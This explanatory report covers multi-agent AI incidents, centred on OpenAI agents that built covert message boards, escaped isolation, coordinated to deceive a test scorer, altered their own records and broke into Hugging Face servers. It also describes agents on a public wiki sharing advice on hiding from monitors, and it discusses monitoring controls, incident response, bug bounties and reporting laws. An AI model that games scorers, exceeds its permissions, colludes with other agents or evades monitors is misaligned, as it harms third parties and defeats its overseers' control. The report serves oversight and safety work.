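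This measure needs a lot of data, since ten agents with two choices each can produce 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). It also can't show whether a third agent is responding to the other two or all three are following a common script, so the experimenter still has to change one agent's behaviour and watch the rest. For agents that do complicated work, it is more practical to ask whether the group achieves something none of its members could have achieved alone.

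### How agents at OpenAI came to share messages

Investigators could ask that question about the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because it began with agents that coordinated without permission. OpenAI was training and testing models between May and July 2026 and intended most of the agents to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store using shared credentials.

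According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the store, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, and the store became a message board. The agents built it using the credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. Some agents were already trying to get round other restrictions, but the message board was unplanned coordination without a breach. Later that month, agents escaped their isolation and reached the internet.

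An internal team noticed the message board in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. That incident began on 4 July, when the agents' combined activity overwhelmed the store and took it offline. It involved aggregation as well as coordination, and the outage was a loss of availability.

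OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board, and withdrew the shared credentials from new work. It resumed its cyber security tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built another board, using what Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* describes as a completely different mechanism. The agents still tended to look for a channel after OpenAI removed the first one. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, a research model not intended for release, while the first board was in use. It reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly shared data without permission. It thinks this habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

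### What 1,200 agents did together

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the events of early July. Two of its staff and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

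The agents were taking a test in which each had to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Most of the agents' joint work went into finding a way to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

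OpenAI was not running that check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The two boards built on 8 July suggest how correlation can lead to coordination. Some agents started a small board, and about five hours later another agent started the main one without knowing about the first. Similar agents with similar impossible tasks had come to the same idea separately. Once they found each other, they began assigning work to one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a proposal. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first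 agent dropped it.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the rest learn about the scorer. An agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its work, so it could not use what it learned from being scored, but other agents that were still running could. METR concluded that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

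The agents were sometimes disorganised. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one asked for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead after about 40 seconds. Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part.

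The episode ended in an ordinary breach. OpenAI found that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July.

OpenAI also ran the models without the system prompts, filters and reviews that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure their full ability. In a later experiment, it found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. The incident is therefore good evidence of what such agents can do together, but not of how often customers' agents will do it.

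### What the investigators could not check

METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Its search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to.

These findings rest on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR didn't catch them lying, but it can't rule that out. The investigators checked samples by hand. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

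The records had gaps too. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of at least one action. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the first message board in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI's account is the main evidence on those questions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

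### When every agent passes but the group fails

When harm comes from aggregation, every agent can pass its own checks while the group fails. Each of the 100 agents obeys its limit of 10 requests a minute, but their combined requests still take the service down. Pricing agents can also pass their checks, because a price 22 per cent above the competitive level may look reasonable to anyone who examines only one seller.

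Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt extend the claim to deliberate misuse. An attacker could give one part of a forbidden task to a model with strong safeguards and the rest to a model without them, so that neither produces anything alarming alone. They present this as a threat to prepare for and report no case of it.

The OpenAI incident supports the claim only in part. A note asking for a missing file would probably pass most checks, but an agent that breaks into another company's servers has failed by any standard, whatever the other agents are doing. OpenAI later ran its review system, which uses a second model to examine risky actions, on some of the agents' records, and it flagged many of the actions as dangerous. Many agents would have failed individual checks if OpenAI had been running such checks during the incident.

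This partly supports the objection that better individual alignment would be enough. An agent that reports an impossible task and stops has no reason to look for a message board, and one that refuses to use stolen credentials can't contribute much to a break-in. Keppo and colleagues found that even pricing agents respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

Large numbers weaken the objection, however. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is

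1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86 per cent. The board matters only if other agents use it, so the others' alignment still counts. But an agent's behaviour in a group may be worse than its behaviour alone. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A test of that agent by itself might have recorded only the hesitation. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

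Alignment also doesn't give an agent the information it needs to avoid overloading a service, such as how many requests the other agents are sending. And pricing agents may do exactly what their owners want, but the owners' interests conflict with those of their customers. Better individual agents would probably have prevented most of what happened in July, but the group would still need limits.

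### Controls for groups of agents

A company can't add up what its agents do unless it knows which agents it has. It should keep a record of each agent's owner, purpose, model, permissions, and start and stop times. Each agent also needs its own credentials. If a thousand agents log in under one name, the login records won't show which one left a message. After one of OpenAI's agents accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 had published keys for this.

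Any place where one agent can write and another can read may become a message board. The company should make shared stores read-only where it can and give each agent separate space for its own files. Closing one channel after an incident is not enough, since OpenAI's agents built a new message board within two days after the store was replaced. OpenAI now isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that high-risk tests can reach. Agents that must cooperate can use an approved, recorded channel. Filtering or rewording their messages might block hidden signals, but Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that it can also remove context and lead to errors.

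Group-level monitoring looks for patterns that don't appear in any single agent's record. It can track total requests and spending, count how many agents use the same unusual location, and raise an alarm when many agents change their behaviour together. Someone then has to act on the alarm. On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

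OpenAI now requires monitors that read the reasoning of its more capable models during all training and tests that involve tools. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Lee and Park's results suggest that this kind of monitor will work less well against agents that coordinate silently.

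Using different models may reduce both correlation and coordination. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the price rise was much smaller when a language model faced a different kind of algorithm. But two models of different sizes cooperated almost as well as two identical ones, and the auction agents that formed cartels came from several developers. A company should test whether its models behave differently together before relying on their variety.

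Limiting the size of a group can make coordination either easier or harder. In the pricing experiments, coordination broke down as the number of sellers rose to five, so a competition authority would rather have more independent sellers. At OpenAI, a larger group had more skills to draw on and more members willing to sacrifice their own tasks. A company that runs agents on a shared system should therefore cap their number, along with their total requests, spending and running time. The amount of work each agent may do also matters, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

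Tests with many agents should use as many as the company plans to deploy. A trial with 50 of the stock-checking agents would send 500 requests a minute and pass, but the full group of 100 would bring the service down. Testers can also make some tasks impossible, cut off a shared service to see whether all the agents retry at once, or plant a note from an unknown agent and count how many agents reply. 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, so testers can't try every combination, but they might increase the group's size in steps and watch for changes at each step.

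A shop can't run its rivals' agents in its own tests, but it can simulate them. It could test its pricing agent against a simulated seller that suddenly cuts its price, and see whether the agent competes for customers or starts a brief price war and then returns to the old price. If the agent does the latter, the shop can change the agent's instructions, the period over which it maximises profit or the price history it receives, and repeat the test.

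## Responding to and reporting incidents in which nothing was breached

Most organisations have a process for noticing when controls fail, judging how serious the failure is and acting on it, but they designed it for break-ins. An alarm sounds, an analyst categorises the event, and the team locks an account or repairs a flaw, then confirms that the same attack no longer works. If an AI system misbehaves while using valid permissions, this process can fail at every step.

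### Where a security process loses the event

Security tools usually monitor network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs. Microsoft points out that an AI incident produces different signals, such as unusual output, a surge in user reports or a change in a content filter's confidence scores. An organisation that doesn't collect these signals may first learn of a problem from customers or social media. Customers may not report a fault that is in their favour.

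If someone reports the problem, the analyst may be able to classify it only as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Microsoft warns that teams without suitable categories will file such cases under "other" and lose useful information. An existing category can also mislead analysts. When AI agents took OpenAI's internal software store offline in July 2026, the company handled the outage as a security incident but did not yet understand the wider implications of the agents' message board.

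Severity is harder to judge when there are no stolen records or hours of downtime to count. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* gives the example of a model whose inaccurate medical guidance is far more serious than its errors on trivia. The severity rating therefore has to reflect who is affected, how, and in what setting.

The behaviour may also not recur when the analyst tries to reproduce it. If an agent mishandles a task in 20 per cent of runs, three attempts will all look normal about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so three good runs do not justify closing the report or declaring a repair successful.

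### Two definitions of an AI incident

Microsoft's remedy is to add categories of harm: content safety violations, manipulation of the model, exposure of training data, and misuse through ordinary language. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, keeps the classic definition, in which an AI security incident is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability "through AI-specific attack vectors". An agent that drifts into paying refunds it should not pay falls outside this definition, because nobody has attacked it and it has lost none of the three properties.

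Their advice on severity is broader than their definition. It includes an OWASP method that scores five kinds of impact from 1 to 4, among them the AI's performance and the organisation's reputation and finances, and takes the highest score as the overall rating. This method would score the bad refunds for their financial impact, but a team that applied the definition strictly would exclude them before scoring.

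An organisation could reasonably define security incidents narrowly if another team handles other incidents and everyone knows where to report each kind. Even Microsoft's categories don't quite fit the refunds, which involve no harmful content, manipulation or exposed data. A shop with an agent should add a category such as "agent exceeded its policy, cause unknown". It shouldn't add many, because Microsoft warns that a longer list confuses staff unless their training is updated to match.

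### The refund agent becomes too generous

Suppose the shop's policy forbids refunds for orders more than thirty days old. In January, when the shop approved its support agent, 2 per cent of the agent's refunds broke this rule. By June the figure is 9 per cent. The shop pays 10,000 refunds a month, averaging £38, so the extra 700 cost it £26,600 a month. If the share rose steadily over five months, the total loss is about £66,500. Each payment was below the £100 limit, and the database recorded it correctly.

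An employee in the finance team discovers the problem when she checks a random sample of 200 refunds and finds that 18 broke the thirty-day rule, compared with 4 in a sample of the same size from January. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap (*z* ≈ 3.1), so she reports it. Microsoft advises organisations never to penalise early reports, because a late report can do much more harm than an unnecessary one.

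An incident lead takes charge and, within the hour, has staff review all claims on orders over thirty days old. There are about 50 a day, which take 100 minutes at two minutes each. Stopping the agent would leave staff with more than 330 claims a day, or about 11 hours' work. Microsoft recommends having at least one containment measure that can take effect within 60 minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

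Meanwhile, an engineer preserves the evidence. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping, at a minimum, the prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches for stored information, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The shop also needs the model version, the system prompt, the settings and a copy of the agent's memory, which the engineer must make before anyone cleans up the original. A shared identifier should link every step of a claim so that investigators can trace it from the customer's message to the payment. Because the logs contain personal data, the shop has to decide before any incident how long to keep them and who may read them.

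The investigators then check whether someone pushed the agent into making the bad refunds. They use the logs to establish what happened and rerun claims only to estimate how often it happens, because a single rerun may give a different result. The model and system prompt haven't changed since January, and the 18 bad refunds went to customers with no card, address or wording in common. But the agent's memory contains 340 notes recording that a goodwill payment calmed a customer. Six came from conversations with one man who kept insisting that the shop makes exceptions for loyal customers. The investigators test copies of the agent on the same 200 late claims.

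| Notes in the agent's memory | Late claims granted |
|---|---|
| All notes | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All except the six suspicious ones | 117 of 200 (58.5%) |
| None | 26 of 200 (13%) |

The notes explain most of the change, and the six suspicious ones make little difference, so the shop records the incident as drift and opens a separate case about the customer. It has already deleted the conversations behind some of the older notes, so the record should state only that investigators found no push, since the deleted conversations could have contained one. If investigators use a language model to read the transcripts, they should first check that it will analyse hostile messages. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safeguards can make it refuse.

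Over the next day, the shop looks for related behaviour and finds that the agent has also been giving out discount vouchers. The lead suspends the vouchers, and the manager responsible for the agent restores its January memory. The lasting repair takes longer. Engineers move the thirty-day rule into the payment software, with an override for managers, and add late claims to the regression tests, which they run with a full memory. They also retest ordinary claims, because a repair can change behaviour that seems unrelated, such as by making the agent reject valid claims for cracked kettles.

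Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with criteria for ending it. The shop checks 200 decisions a week for four weeks. It includes vouchers and refusals in these checks because the payment software now blocks late refunds. The shop then examines why nobody noticed the problem for five months. The monthly report had shown only total refunds, which rose by about 7.5 per cent, and managers had attributed the rise to higher sales.

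| Step | Records needed | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | January baseline, checked samples, the policy in force on each date | Any employee may report; the incident lead opens the case |
| Evidence | Linked logs, configuration, copy of the memory | An engineer saves them; the privacy officer controls access |
| Deciding whether someone pushed it | Source and date of each note, accounts that received bad refunds, test results | Security and AI staff decide together |
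| Containment | Each measure, its time, and the claims it affected | The duty manager may restrict the agent, its manager may roll it back, and the incident lead may stop it |
| Repair | Old and new configurations, regression tests, weekly samples | The agent's manager approves; someone outside the repair team checks |
| Review | Timeline, total loss, final label | The incident lead closes the case |

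The duty manager should be able to restrict the agent without asking anyone, because a restriction is mild and easy to undo. Stopping the agent disrupts the whole service, so the lead should normally make that decision. The duty manager also needs written authority to stop the agent if the lead is asleep and it is losing money quickly.

### How Cisco labels an incident

The shop also has to choose the final label. Cisco has written detailed specifications for its categories of agent failure, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in each, so that an AI model can apply them to every case. A person couldn't keep so much detail in mind. But the model may make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging, so staff should check a sample of its labels.

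Because Cisco judges the whole sequence of actions, the label depends partly on who corrects a mistake. If the agent starts to prepare a refund for a 60-day-old order, then checks the purchase date and cancels before paying, it has corrected itself. If an employee notices the date and cancels the payment, the result for the customer is the same, but the agent gets no credit for the correction. Crediting the agent would make one with very attentive supervisors appear safer than it is, and the shop might then remove the supervisors.

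If the shop verifies that a rollback has fully restored the intended state, it may clear the label that describes the outcome, but the violation of authority stays in the incident record. In the shop's case the outcome label stays too, because restoring the January memory doesn't bring back £66,500. Replit's customer recovered his database, but by this rule the record should still show that an agent deleted it during a code freeze.

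Recording violations helps estimate risk. If an agent exceeds its authority ten times and staff undo the damage each time, a record of outcomes alone would be empty, even though the next violation might cause damage they can't undo.

### What outsiders can report

A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The main AI developers pay well for security vulnerabilities but differ in how they treat harmful behaviour.

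OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material. It excludes general jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's separate security programme now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, about 23 times as much (Help Net Security, 2026).

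Microsoft rates the severity of security vulnerabilities in its AI systems but classes content problems, such as unfair treatment of particular groups, only as in or out of scope for investigation. Under the rules of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers can submit these problems as "AI derived harm" but receive no award for them. Microsoft advises other organisations that severity should reflect who is affected, which goes further than its own ratings for outside reports.

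Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company said it cared deeply about these issues but did not think a reward programme was the right way to handle content. It asks people to use the reporting tools inside its products instead.

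Under rules from May 2026, Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted applicants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a technique that works across a wide range of requests) that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

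| Company | Highest advertised security reward | Harmful behaviour that is not a security vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $172,000 with bonuses | Up to $7,500 for some cases with material harm |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | $30,000, with more at its discretion | Accepts reports but pays no bounty |
| Google (AI products) | $30,000 | Reports through the product |
| Anthropic | Not stated in its public rules | Reports by email; up to $35,000 in the biological jailbreak programme |

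Bug bounties suit flaws that a researcher can demonstrate and an engineer can fix. Microsoft requires Copilot vulnerabilities to be reproducible on the latest version, and OpenAI requires prompt injections that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time. An attack that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts would be alarming in a popular product, but a researcher who tried it ten times would have only about a 15 per cent chance of seeing the five or more successes needed to meet OpenAI's threshold.

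Any of these programmes would be poorly suited to the shop's problem. A customer who sees one refund cannot tell from it that the agent has changed since January. The report would also have to go to the shop, because the fault was in its agent's memory and not in the developer's model. Deployers therefore need their own reporting channel as well as regular checks.

### When a developer should tell the public

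How a company classifies an incident can also determine whether outsiders hear about it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which shared advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page.

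Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents could write on it without breaking in. OpenAI knew about the episode but disclosed it only after Reuters reported it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Whether or not that classification was right, the wiki's moderators had to clean up thousands of unwanted edits, and the public had good reason to want to know about agents that evaded attempts to stop them.

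Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI admitting that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that don't look like traditional security incidents. The company published its own voluntary standard in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Investigators then decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. It sets no deadline for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones.

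One of the six reports shows the kind of event that a process built around breaches would probably never publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that OpenAI was testing in October 2025 on its ability to cite public data. The model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite the file. OpenAI disclosed the case eleven months later.

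OpenAI warns that published incident reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The number of unpublished cases may be large. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or safeguards, most of which caused no known tangible harm. Publishing every incident would make the important ones hard to find, but when reporting is voluntary, the company decides which ones are important.

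### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

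- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
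- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the first of these necessarily involves a breach. A model that deceived its developer could trigger a report even if it hurt no one and entered no forbidden system, but only if the developer concluded that catastrophic risk had materially increased. This category comes closest to fitting the wiki episode, in which agents hid their behaviour from monitors. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events.

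New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow the Californian model closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline doesn't help with most behavioural incidents, because it applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention a security breach. If recruitment software rejected qualified women because of their sex, for example, the incident could be reportable even if every login was valid and every record was accurate.

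Two articles of the Act use this definition. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, once the high-risk rules apply to them. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for these developers that depend on the harm. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code.

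| Law | Who reports | Deadline | When an event without a breach counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Loss of control with death or injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | Much the same cases as in California |
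| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Any of the serious consequences in the Act's definition |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The same consequences |

None of these laws would require the shop to report its refunds. It doesn't develop frontier models, its agent isn't a high-risk system, and £66,500 is far from catastrophic harm. A bank with a similar problem might have other duties. Meghnagi and colleagues note that the EU's rules on essential services (NIS2) and on financial firms' technology (DORA) may require notification when an AI incident affects critical processes.

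The European Commission told reporters in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when. OpenAI had therefore reported to a regulator an event that it had decided not to make public as a security incident. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about other cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

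### The Commission's planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Formal proceedings had not begun, although some reports called this an investigation.

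Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

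The dispute is likely to depend on whether the Act applies to models under test. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

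These cases all involve agents that got into other organisations' systems, so they won't directly settle how the Act treats harm without a breach. The argument about risk assessment could matter more for such harm, because a developer can assess a risk badly even if its agents break into nothing.
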